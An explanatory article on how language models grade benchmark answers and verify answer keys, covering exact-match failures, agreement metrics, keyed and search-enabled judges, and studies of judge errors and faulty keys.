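# Language models as graders and verifiers of benchmark labels

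## What a benchmark label is and where a language model enters

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. Most of the systems they test today are large language models, programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to write replies to requests. Marking used to be done by a short program that compared each answer with a stored one. Language models now do much of the marking. They also check factual claims against the web and help write and correct the stored answers. A benchmark score may therefore depend on both the model being tested and the model marking its answers, and researchers disagree about how far to trust the marking model.

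Suppose a general-knowledge benchmark contains the question "In what year did the Veltham Bridge open?" (the bridge is invented). This question is an item. The model under test returns a response, perhaps "It opened in 1934." The benchmark's builders have stored a reference answer, 1934, and the reference answers to all the items make up the answer key. A marker compares the response with the key and records a mark, correct or incorrect. The score is the share of responses marked correct.

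Some benchmarks contain claims instead of questions, and their answer keys give a verdict on each claim. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for checking research reports that AI systems write, uses three verdicts: supported, inconclusive and contradictory. A "label" is any entry in an answer key, whether it is an answer to a question, such as a year, or a verdict on a claim.

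*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. If answers are marked incorrectly, the metric is less accurate, even when the task is well designed.

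### Why string comparison fails

Exact match takes little compute and gives the same result every time. The program typically lowercases the response and the reference answers, removes punctuation and articles, and checks whether the response matches any reference answer. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found that 81.3% used exact match for at least some of their scoring, while 17.1% used a language model.

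Exact string matching suits multiple-choice items, where the whole response is a letter. When a model answers in its own words, matching can reject a correct answer because it is worded differently from the key. "It opened in 1934" does not match "1934", and "0.5" does not match "1/2". *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of "the FBI", which does not match a key that holds "Federal Bureau of Investigation".

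Exact match can reject a large share of correct answers. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, had people re-mark twelve systems' answers to 301 questions from a popular benchmark. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human marking. One question asked for a former name of Beijing. The key listed "Peking", so exact match rejected "Jicheng", which is also correct. Human marking also changed the ranking of the systems. When InstructGPT had sample questions and answers to imitate, it scored 33.9% by exact match, behind the 53.2% of EMDR², a system built for question answering. Under human marking, InstructGPT led 75.8% to 73.1%.

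Looser rules help, but they can also accept wrong answers. A program that accepts any response containing "1934" will also accept "It did not open in 1934." Careful rules for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports that nearly everything such rules accept is right, but that on average they recognise only 86 to 93% of correct answers, and 35 to 58% on general-science questions. Small configuration choices matter a great deal. Four set-ups of widely used mathematics checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of the same rewritten, mathematically identical answers.

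### Three jobs for a model

A language model that returns a verdict on a response, a claim or a label is called a judge. The word covers three different jobs.

In keyed grading, the judge is given the item, the reference answer and the response, and decides only whether the response matches the reference. If the question is when a bridge opened, the judge doesn't have to provide the year, only recognize that "It opened in 1934" and "1934" give the same answer. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions, uses OpenAI's GPT-5 this way to label each response "correct" or "incorrect". For items with whole-number answers, *KCSAT-ML* also compared the judge with a fixed rule, and the two agreed on 99.31% of 70,431 responses. These are about the easiest cases to grade, because the key is a single number and the rule had already found a final answer in the response.

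A search-enabled judge can check a response or claim without an answer key. It sends queries to a search engine, reads the results and returns a verdict. According to Huang and colleagues, earlier claim checkers such as SAFE usually split a long text into separate claims, search the web for each, and compare the claim with the returned snippets. Their own checker reads further into the documents and can search again if the evidence seems insufficient. Both kinds of judge have to establish what is true, which is harder than recognising that a response matches a key. They are useful because a single research report may contain hundreds of claims for which nobody has written a key.

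The remaining job is to write or check the key itself. Models write items and answers, and Bean and colleagues found model-generated material in 31.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed. Models also check keys that people wrote. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave the items of fifteen older benchmarks to several models and inspected by hand every item on which at least one model's answer differed from the key. A mistake in the key can do more damage than a mistake in marking one response, because it can spoil the mark of every model tested on that item.

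### Sensitivity, specificity and kappa

Two rates describe how well a judge marks. Sensitivity is the share of truly correct responses that the judge marks correct. Specificity is the share of truly incorrect responses that it marks incorrect. Take 100 invented responses from a strong model, 90 of them right:

| | Truly correct | Truly incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge marks "correct" | 88 | 7 | 95 |
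| Judge marks "incorrect" | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The judge agrees with the truth on 88 + 3 = 91 of the 100 responses, so its percentage agreement is 91%. Its sensitivity is 88/90, or about 98%, but its specificity is only 3/10, or 30%, because it accepts seven of the ten wrong answers. As a result, the model under test scores 95% when its true accuracy is 90%.

Now replace the judge with a program that prints "correct" every time. It agrees with the truth on 90 responses out of 100, one fewer than the judge, and it has done no marking at all. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same extreme case to show the danger: a judge that accepts everything reports a score of 100% whatever the true figure is. When most responses are correct, percentage agreement mainly measures how readily the marker accepts, and hardly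 registers whether it can catch a mistake. (Statisticians can correct the score if they know both rates.)

Cohen's kappa is the usual attempt to repair percentage agreement. It compares the agreement that two markers reach with the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each marker gave verdicts at its usual rate without looking at the responses. In the table, the truth is "correct" 90% of the time and the judge's verdict is "correct" 95% of the time. By chance, they would agree on "correct" in 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 of cases and on "incorrect" in 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, so p_e = 0.86. Kappa is then (0.91 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86), or about 0.36. The program that accepts everything gets a kappa of zero. *AdversaBench* (2026) gives the usual reading, in which values above 0.8 are strong and values from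 0.6 to 0.8 are moderate, so the judge's kappa is poor despite its 91% agreement with the truth.

Kappa also has a weakness, which *AdversaBench* traces to Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990). When one label dominates, chance agreement rises and kappa falls, even for a good marker. A judge with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity has a kappa of 0.90 if half the responses are correct, but about 0.63 if 95% of them are. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, therefore advise against choosing judges by kappa. They add that kappa measures consistency between two sources of labels, whereas the person choosing a judge wants to know how often it is right. They prefer the plain average of sensitivity and specificity, which does not change with the proportion of correct responses. This average is 64% for the judge in the table and 50% for the program that accepts everything.

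Sensitivity and specificity also show which way a judge leans, which a single agreement figure hides. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, compared a model judge with human markers and found 88.3% agreement. Of all responses, 10.8% were accepted by people but rejected by the judge, and only 0.9% were rejected by people but accepted by the judge. The judge therefore had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of about 97%, and its errors lowered the score from 72.0% to 62.1%. This judge leans towards strictness, the reverse of the invented judge above. Gupta and Joshi conclude that model judges more often lean towards accepting, with exceptions.

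All these figures need a calibration set, a group of items with trusted labels against which to compare the judge's verdicts. The set has to contain enough wrong responses. With only ten, as in the table, one more caught mistake would lift the specificity from 30% to 40%. In practice, the trusted labels come from people. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of governments, tells evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. Lee and colleagues define the true label as the human one, assuming that people agree or have a procedure for settling their differences. Huang and colleagues use one symbol for the label that a person recorded and another for the true label, which nobody observes directly. The choice of human reference can change the result substantially.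 *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time and with the majority of experts 51% of the time.

### How a recorded mark comes to be false

The Veltham Bridge item can go wrong in four ways. First, suppose the item's writer took the date from a plaque about the start of construction, so the answer key lists 1931. The correct response, "1934", gets no points, and "1931" gets one.

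Or suppose the bridge opened to trains in 1934 and to cars in 1936. The question does not specify which opening, so any single year in the key is arbitrary. This and the wrong date are both label errors, which are entries in the key that are wrong or that belong to an item with no single right answer. Annotation noise is the broader term for the label errors and inconsistencies that the people or models who made a key leave in it.

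Badly posed items may be a more common problem than wrong answer keys. Across fourteen of their fifteen benchmarks, Vendrow and colleagues removed 310 of 3,062 sampled items as badly posed and corrected the key on only 26. (The fifteenth, a set of questions about pictures, needed new labels throughout.) One school mathematics problem contradicted itself, giving ten cattle stalls at the start and twenty at the end. However, 193 of the 310 came from reading-comprehension sets, largely because the questions were so open that nobody could list every acceptable answer. That is a serious fault if a program grades by comparing strings, but perhaps a smaller one if a judge can recognise an answer missing from the list. People have trouble with such items too. Kamalloo and colleagues' two markers disagreed on 202 of 1,490 answers, mostly where the question was ambiguous, asked for a list or depended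 on the date. As a practical test, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, proposes that two experts working separately should reach the same verdict.

A judge may misread a response even when the key is right. Suppose the key gives 1934 as the year a building opened, and a model answers, "Builders finished it in 1934, but it opened the following spring." The judge finds "1934" in the response and marks it correct. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes this error among judges that check work against written criteria. They treat meeting part of a criterion as meeting all of it. The paper also describes the opposite error, in which the judge adds requirements that nobody set. Such a judge might reject "1934" because the response leaves out the month.

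A search-enabled judge can also misread its evidence. When checking the response "1934" without a key, it retrieves an accurate article about another Veltham Bridge, in a different county, which opened in 1952. It then cites that article and marks the response incorrect.

A judge makes an error when its verdict on an answer is false, whether or not the verdict agrees with the key. So a judge can contradict the key and be right. A judge that is given the key can also compare an answer with it correctly and still return a false verdict because the key is wrong. Two errors can even cancel out. If the correct answer is 1934 but the key lists 1931, a judge that mistakenly accepts "1934" as a match returns a true verdict by luck. If an item has one right answer and the judge and key disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Both can be wrong even when they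 agree.

Researchers have drawn three conclusions from this. Some would grade by the answer key and have the model only compare responses with it, because the judge then needs little knowledge of its own and every response is held to the same standard. Others think a model that can search may judge without a key, at least where no one could write reference answers for everything a model might assert. Huang and colleagues think the key itself should change when a model finds better evidence than the evidence behind the current label. These camps disagree about how often errors in searching and reasoning lead to a wrong verdict, which is more likely to be wrong when judge and key disagree, and whether agreement among several models is evidence against a key or only a sign that the models make the same mistakes. They also need a way to separate judge error from errors in human labels, because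 judges are usually measured against those labels.

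## First view: the answer key decides and the model only compares

Comparing a response with a key usually takes far less knowledge than answering the question, which is the main argument for keyed grading. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to mark thirteen models on 1,000 short factual questions. GPT-4.1 was also one of the thirteen, and without web search it answered only 39.8% of the questions correctly. It could still mark Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered 55.3% correctly, because the key supplied the facts GPT-4.1 lacked.

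With a key, the judge also grades every response by the same standard. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) tested a substitute for the key, in which the judge answers the question itself and uses that answer as the reference. This helped the judge catch wrong responses when its own answer was right, but led it to mark down correct responses when its answer was wrong. People who write a key make mistakes too, but they can publish the key, check it and correct it once for everyone. Grading with a key also takes little compute, because the judge reads a few lines, does no searching and can return a single letter.

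The argument depends on the question having one answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied the information given to judges on seven datasets. They found that a reference answer helped on single-answer questions but not on news summaries, where many versions are acceptable. On the summaries, the average of sensitivity and specificity was 0.552 for judges given a correct reference summary and 0.565 for judges given neither the reference nor the news article, where guessing would score 0.5. Giving judges the article made their complaints more accurate, but adding the reference removed 82% of that gain.

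### A grader prompt, rule by rule

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents SimpleQA, the larger set from which SimpleQA Verified comes, which was designed for grading against an answer key. Annotators had to write questions with a single indisputable answer, for example by asking "which city" instead of "where". A second annotator answered each question independently, and only questions where the two answers matched were kept, which left 4,326. The judge, a version of ChatGPT, receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and returns A for correct, B for incorrect or C for not attempted.

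The prompt is 963 words long and consists mostly of examples and rules. Its main example asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, with Malia and Sasha as the reference answer:

| Response | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both names, in lower case and reverse order | Correct | Only the meaning counts |
| Both names, with a remark that the model isn't sure | Correct | Hedging is fine if the full answer is there |
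| Malia, Sasha and Susan | Incorrect | The third name contradicts the key |
| Three children, names unknown | Incorrect | The number contradicts the key |
| Two children, one called Malia, the other name unknown | Not attempted | Incomplete, but nothing contradicts the key |

The judge also accepts misspelt names and answers that omit details the question implies. "San Francisco" is enough when the question asks for a city and the key has "San Francisco, California". Numbers must match to the last significant figure in the key, so 124,000 matches a key of "120k" and 113,000 does not. One of the prompt's examples breaks this rule by accepting 1.75 m for a height of 1.73 m.

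The third grade matters because SimpleQA's F-score combines two shares: correct answers among all questions, and correct answers among the questions the model attempted. If c, i and n are the numbers of correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, then

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

With 40 responses correct, 30 incorrect and 30 not attempted, F is 47.1%. If the judge mislabels ten of the "not attempted" responses as "incorrect", F falls to 44.4%, although the model's responses are the same.

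Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses, 100 of each grade, and disagreed with the judge on only two. They had a third annotator answer 1,000 of the questions, and the judge rejected 56 of those answers, 15 of them by mistake. Those 15 are under 2% of the annotator's correct answers but more than a quarter of all rejections. Another 28 rejections came from faulty items, so the team estimated the benchmark's error rate at about 3%.

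Judges given an answer key did less well in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026). Three judges comparing responses with the key agreed 89.4% of the time, and judge verdicts matched human annotations 84% of the time.

To find responses that the SimpleQA judge graded inconsistently, Haas and colleagues had it grade each response ten times, at a setting that makes its verdicts vary more, and read those with the most divided grades. One response named the right governor of Assam but added that his term ended in 1950, while the question implied 1949. The 2024 prompt allows a hedged answer only if it contains no incorrect information. The revised prompt tells the judge to ignore anything beyond the direct answer unless it contradicts the answer key.

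They also wrote acceptable ranges into the key. A reference answer of 8,282 became "anything between 8199 and 8365", so a response of 8,333 changed from incorrect to correct. On the same 1,073 questions, this step raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5% to 58.4%. The judge no longer has to decide how much error to accept, and readers can see the accepted range in the key and dispute it.

Small differences in a prompt's wording can change what a grade means. A response that offers three possible pairs of names and chooses none is incorrect under the 2024 prompt and not attempted under the revised one. *Cortex* (2026) uses the same three grades in a prompt of a few lines, and counts a response as incorrect if it is incomplete or "adds a false claim". If the added claim concerns something the key doesn't mention, the judge has to use its own knowledge to call it false, which is more than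 comparing the response with the key.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, apply keyed grading to 2,500 much harder questions, written by experts, that are either multiple-choice or have a short exact answer. They rejected any question that leading models could already answer. Their judge is o3-mini, a small OpenAI model. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, reused the exam's judge prompt without its request for a confidence score. In their version, the judge extracts the final answer from the response, explains how it compares with the reference answer, and then records whether it is correct. The judge must treat the reference answer as right, so any error in the exam's key directly affects the scores.

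### How the scoring rule alone moves a score

Many multiple-choice benchmarks use a short program instead of a judge. The program looks for the letter the model chose and applies a fallback rule if it can't find one. In *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, Hasan and Lwowski (2026) audited the official scoring programs of eight benchmarks that combine questions with pictures. They ran the programs on stored responses from five open models, each small enough to fit on a single consumer graphics card, and changed only the fallback rule.

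One of the benchmarks, MMAD, includes questions about whether an industrial part is defective. A model answered one of them with "The object is a nail." When a response has no clear letter, MMAD picks the option whose spelling is closest to it, however distant. The closest option was "Yes", which was correct, so the model got credit for an answer it never gave. Pixtral-12B scored 65.6% under this rule, but 44.4% when responses without a clear letter counted as wrong. The same change lowered Llama-3.2-11B's score from 74.1% to 52.2%. The other three models always gave a clear letter, so their scores did not change.

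Both rules misgraded some of the unclear responses. Human readers checked 110 of these responses and found that the model had chosen an option in only 23% of them, yet the closest-spelling rule marked 72% as correct. The rule that counted them all as wrong rejected the 17% that gave the right answer in words, such as "No."

A program that extracts answers can misgrade a model even when the model answers clearly. ScienceQA's program accepts "The answer is B." but not "The answer is (B)." Accepting both forms raised Llama's score from 44.8% to 74.3%. On MMAD, a model that reasons before answering always gave a readable letter, but it also repeated the options while reasoning. It scored 78.4% when the program took the last letter in the response and 68.9% when it took the first.

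The audit concerns programs, but it also supports using a model to read responses. Hasan and Lwowski gave Claude Opus 4.8 the question, the options and the response, and hid the key. For 127 of 130 responses, it agreed with human readers about which option, if any, the tested model had chosen. This task is even narrower than grading with a key, and a model that never sees the key can't overrule it. This approach works when the answer is a letter, but with open answers someone still has to decide whether two different expressions mean the same thing.

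### Omni-MATH-2: when comparing is itself hard

Omni-MATH is a set of 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems. It comes with Omni-Judge, a low-cost open model trained to compare responses with reference answers. Ballon and colleagues cleaned the set to produce Omni-MATH-2. A mathematician went through all the problems twice, and the team edited 647 and tagged 247 as unsuitable for ordinary marking. Of the tagged problems, 115 required a proof, 61 came with an image, 54 required an estimate and 25 were unusable, with some problems in more than one group.

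The tagged problems show how comparison can fail even when the reference answer is true. One problem is to find the perimeter of a figure that is missing from the dataset, and the answer in the key is 23. GPT-5 asked for the figure, and Omni-Judge marked it incorrect. GPT-5 pointed out missing information in 28 such problems. GPT-5 mini, a cheaper version of the same model, marked all 28 responses incorrect, and Omni-Judge marked 27. Another problem is to prove or disprove that a certain circle exists. GPT-5 proved that it does and gave "True" as its final answer. Omni-Judge rejected this because the answer in the key is "Proven: such a circle S exists."

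Five models then answered the remaining 4,181 problems, and both judges marked the responses:

| Model | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro ranks third when graded by Omni-Judge and first when graded by GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini gives it the higher score, and the gap grows from 3.3 points on the easiest quarter of the problems to 12.0 on the hardest. For Kimi K2 Thinking, however, Omni-Judge's score on the hardest quarter is 3.9 points higher than GPT-5 mini's. Adding the same number of points to every model's score would therefore not correct the ranking.

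Two judges can also give a model similar scores while disagreeing on many of its responses. Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini gave GPT-5 scores about one point apart, a difference of some 44 responses, but they disagreed on 338. Omni-Judge must have rejected roughly 190 responses that GPT-5 mini accepted and accepted roughly 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected, so most of the disagreements cancelled out in the total.

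Two mathematicians reviewed 100 of the 338 disagreements and decided which judge was wrong about the mathematics. In 14 cases the dataset was at fault. Omni-Judge was wrong in 81 of the others and GPT-5 mini in three, so Omni-Judge made 96.4% of the judge errors, the study's headline figure. The published counts leave two cases unassigned. Omni-Judge's usual mistake was rejecting an answer that was equal to the key, such as (3 + √93)/6 when the key had 1/2 + √93/6.

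Some comparisons were much harder. One problem arranges the numbers from 1 to n in any order, as a₁, a₂ and so on, and asks for the smallest possible total of min(aᵢ, 2i − 1). The key leaves the answer as a sum:

Σ min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1), for i from 1 to n

GPT-5 answered n(n + 1)/3, rounded up to a whole number. For n = 4, the key's sum is 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7, and GPT-5's formula gives 6.67, which rounds up to 7.

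To check that the two expressions always agree, let m be the whole part of (n + 2)/3. Up to i = m, the smaller term is 2i − 1, and the first m odd numbers add up to m². After that, the smaller term is n + 1 − i, and these terms add up to (n − m)(n − m + 1)/2. The total is n(n + 1)/3, rounded up if it isn't a whole number. GPT-5 mini split the sum in a similar way and accepted the answer. Omni-Judge rejected it on the grounds that only one of the two expressions involved rounding up. The mathematicians used a panel of five models to help confirm that the answers were equal.

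GPT-5 mini did well at judging responses from the larger GPT-5, although the study's title suggests that a judge can't mark a model stronger than itself. The judge needs only enough skill to compare the response with the answer key, which may be much less than the model needed to find the answer. Recognising a name takes almost no skill, while recognising an equivalent formula can take real algebra. On the tagged problems, the team reviewed 176 disagreements across all five models and found Omni-Judge wrong in 64.8% and GPT-5 mini wrong in 6.8%. The evidence for GPT-5 mini is incomplete because, on the other 4,181 problems, the mathematicians reviewed only disagreements over GPT-5's responses and would have missed any mistake that both judges made. Both judges did make the same mistake when they rejected GPT-5's requests for missing information.

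### When the key is wrong

Of the 14 dataset faults, 11 were wrong or incomplete reference answers and three were badly posed problems. One problem is to find all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four: (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). GPT-5 answered that the solutions are the infinitely many pairs satisfying m² + n² = 5(mn − 1). The key is incomplete because it omits (9, 2), for which m² + n² = 85, mn − 1 = 17, and 85 = 5 × 17. The solution stored with the problem shows that the smallest pair must contain a 1, but then treats the small pairs as the only ones.

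GPT-5 mini followed its instructions and rejected GPT-5's answer because the answer included pairs that the key did not list, but its verdict was false. Omni-Judge found the key's four pairs among GPT-5's solutions, wrongly treated the two answers as equivalent, and so reached the correct verdict by accident. By the study's count, GPT-5 mini was wrong in nine of the 14 cases where the dataset was at fault, and Omni-Judge in five. The numbers are small, but the grader that was better at comparing answers with the key did worse when the key was at fault.

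When a model grades by an answer key, errors in the key carry over into the scores. Letting the model overrule the key might avoid some of these errors, but the model would then no longer be a keyed grader, and its own mistakes would enter the scores instead.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, measured how judges behave in this position by putting false answers into the key. They took questions from four datasets and replaced each reference answer either with a random answer of the same type or with a plausible wrong one. They kept only false answers that conflicted with what the judges themselves believed. Thirteen judges, using the SimpleQA prompt, then marked one response that matched the false key and one that gave the original, true answer. These are the results for some of the judges on NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions:

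| Judge | Accepts a match with a random false key | Accepts a match with a plausible false key | Accepts the true answer against a plausible false key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.8% | 71.2% | 3.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 80.7% | 6.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 74.9% | 99.3% | 26.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 98.2% | 99.3% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 99.6% | 3.0% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that judges often disregard the key and that larger models are no less prone to this. That fits most of the judges they tested, but not GPT-5 or the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B, which accepted nearly every response that matched the key. Random replacements are also a harsh test because they can be implausible. One false key named the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. Real mistakes in a key are more likely to be plausible, and judges followed plausible false keys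 much more often than random ones.

GPT-5's result is nearly ideal for keyed grading. It also means that when a key is wrong but plausible, GPT-5 credits almost all responses that repeat the error and almost none that give the true answer. GPT-4o followed wrong keys less often, but true answers rarely benefited. With random false keys, it rejected 73.2% of the responses that matched the key, but also 91.7% of the true answers.

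The judges departed from the key most often on stable facts and well-known names, and least often on facts that change quickly. Models are most likely to have learned the stable and well-known facts, but a key is more likely to be out of date on the changing ones. When the false key matched a judge's own wrong answer, the judge followed it about as well as it followed a true one, so a judge's departures from the key don't catch errors that the two share.

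Changing the prompt only partly solved the problem. GPT-4o's marking was 37.3 percentage points less accurate with random false keys than with true ones. Telling the model to rely only on the reference answer cut the gap to 22.5 points. Asking it to reason step by step widened the gap to 40.3 points overall, and from 48.7 to 66.2 on science questions. The researchers read 50 of the verdicts that had become wrong with step-by-step reasoning, and in these the extra reasoning contained arguments against the key. When the false keys were plausible, step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap instead.

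Judges sometimes overrule a key without such provocation. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 verdicts from a keyed judge and found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the key covered only one reading of it. The response correctly answered a more obvious reading and stated which one it had chosen. The judge ignored the reference answer and accepted the response. This was a mistake according to the key, though many people would have given the same mark.

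Even so, errors are easier to fix when the judge reliably follows the key. Correcting a wrong entry and regrading the stored responses removes the false verdicts that entry caused. If the judge instead uses its own answers on some items, some errors will remain after the key is corrected.

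## Second view: a model that can search may judge without a key

Some questions can't be graded reliably against a fixed answer key. A model asked for a long history of the Veltham Bridge may make sixty claims about engineers, costs and dates, then sixty different ones the next time, so nobody can write a key that covers them all. Other questions have one short answer that keeps changing. *SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) gives the example "Where is EMNLP this year?", which asks about a yearly conference on language technology. The answer was Suzhou, China, in 2025 and is Hungary in 2026, so a grader using a key from 2025 would mark correct 2026 responses wrong.

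People are slow at checking responses as they arrive, and they make mistakes. Huang and colleagues report that one difficult claim in a research report can take hours to verify. They asked PhD-level specialists to check reports on their own subjects, and hid among the claims 143 items that the team had already established as true or false. The specialists were right on 60.8% of these. Because 120 of the items contained a planted error, such as two papers with their findings swapped, readers inclined to trust the reports would do badly, while someone who rejected every item would have scored 84%.

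Ordinary readers with a search engine also make mistakes. In *CANDY* (2025), a study of Chinese misinformation, people who searched the web judged between 72.3% and 82.0% of the newer claims correctly, depending on their education. But a language model working alone scored 71%, and *CANDY* concludes that models aren't ready to check facts without human oversight.

Defenders of search-enabled judges answer that a model can read more than a person has time to read. Huang and colleagues' checker, DeepFact-Eval, keeps up to 40 sources for a claim. Badshah and colleagues' judge, SAGE, grades a response in about 26 seconds for less than half a cent.

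Searching matters because a judge with neither a key nor a search engine accepts too many wrong answers. Asked who sang the theme song of the television show *Half & Half*, one model answered "Erica Campbell", and judges working from memory accepted it. SAGE found sources naming Melonie Daniels and rejected the answer. When GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, graded its own answers to one set of questions from memory, it passed 81% of them. With SAGE's searches it passed 64%, close to the 63% the answers scored on word overlap with the key.

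### Three designs and one claim

Researchers usually compare later checkers with SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). SAFE grades long answers. A language model splits the answer into single facts and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, for instance by replacing "it" with a name. The model then sets aside facts that are irrelevant to the question. For each remaining fact, it sends queries to Google and decides whether the short text snippets in the search results support the fact.

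SAGE grades a short answer to a question. It writes its first query from the question alone, without assuming that the response is correct. It retrieves up to three snippets, summarises them, and compares the summary with the response. In this comparison, which Badshah and colleagues call reflection, it records whether the evidence supports the response, contradicts it or is inconclusive, and what evidence is still missing. The next query searches for the missing evidence. SAGE always runs three rounds, even if the first one settles the question. The model then reads its whole record of queries, summaries and reflections and returns "correct" or "incorrect" with a reason.

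To grade a sentence in a research report, DeepFact-Eval first reads the whole report. It then plans up to five queries on different aspects of the subject, retrieves documents and has a cheaper model summarise them. Because a summary may leave out the detail the claim depends on, it also asks follow-up questions about each document. If there is still too little evidence, it plans one more round of queries. It marks the whole sentence as contradicted if any part of it is contradicted.

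Suppose a report on the Veltham Bridge contains the sentence "It opened in 1934 and carried cars from the first day." As before, the bridge opened to trains in 1934 and to cars in 1936, and another Veltham Bridge stands in a different county.

SAFE would split the sentence into two claims: the Veltham Bridge opened in 1934, and the Veltham Bridge carried cars from the day it opened. It would find snippets that support the first claim. For the second, it might find a snippet reading "road and rail bridge, opened 1934" and wrongly accept the claim. If it found nothing, it would correctly reject the claim, but only for lack of evidence.

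SAGE needs a question, so suppose the question is "What traffic did the Veltham Bridge carry when it opened?" and the response is "Trains and cars." Its first search finds the same "road and rail" snippet. In the reflection step, SAGE should then record that no source gives a date for the road, and its second search would be for when the road deck opened. If a snippet gives 1936, SAGE rejects the response. But SAGE reads only snippets, so it will miss the date if it appears only on page 14 of a county history.

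DeepFact-Eval would use the rest of the report to identify which of the two bridges the sentence describes. It would then open the county history, whose summary might give only 1934 as the bridge's date, and search the full text for when cars first crossed. It would find the answer on page 14 and mark the whole sentence as contradicted. A careful run of SAFE would count one fact in the sentence as right and one as wrong, so the two designs can reach the same findings about the bridge and still produce different scores.

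### How often the judges agree with people

Jerry Wei and colleagues compared SAFE with crowdworkers on about 16,000 facts from biographies that models had written. The two agreed on 72% of them. The researchers reviewed 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. However, the crowdworkers had labelled the facts for an earlier study, FActScore, which restricted them to preset Wikipedia pages, while SAFE and the researchers could search the web. Some of the crowdworkers' supposed mistakes may have been correct readings of the pages they had.

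More searching does not always help. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) presents a simpler checker, BAFE, which relies mainly on Wikipedia and makes one Google search per fact, while SAFE makes five. BAFE matched the majority verdict of three annotators with full internet access more often than SAFE did, at less than a seventh of the cost. SAFE's five searches often returned the same pages, and the study suggests that the extra results distracted the model.

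SAGE gained from repeated searches, perhaps because each of its queries responds to what the last one failed to find. Three graduate researchers marked 1,800 responses to questions from two datasets: AmbigQA, whose questions have more than one reasonable reading, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several sources. Badshah and colleagues compared the majority verdict with those of several judges. The table gives Cohen's kappa for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, judging from memory and with SAGE, and for a larger model, GPT-4, grading by the key:

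| Questions | Model that answered | GPT-4o mini, from memory | GPT-4o mini, with SAGE | GPT-4, with the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| AmbigQA | GPT-4o mini | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| AmbigQA | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-3.5 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o mini | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| HotpotQA | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

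Searching improved every figure by at least 0.30. With search, the small model agreed with people more than the grader with the answer key did on the ambiguous questions, but less on the questions that combine several facts. All of these models are now old, and a stronger judge would probably do better. SAGE also worked less well with weaker judges.

A further test used GPT-4o mini as both answerer and judge to separate the effect of a single search from that of repeated searches. On AmbigQA, kappa rose from 0.38 to 0.65 when the judge got the results of a single search. Adding the summary and the reflection raised it to 0.74, and the full three rounds raised it to 0.91. A fourth round made the judge worse because redundant sources accumulated. SAGE's kappa on AmbigQA was 0.91 with its usual search service, but 0.85 with Brave and 0.70 with Tavily. On HotpotQA, kappa differed by at most 0.04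 across the three services.

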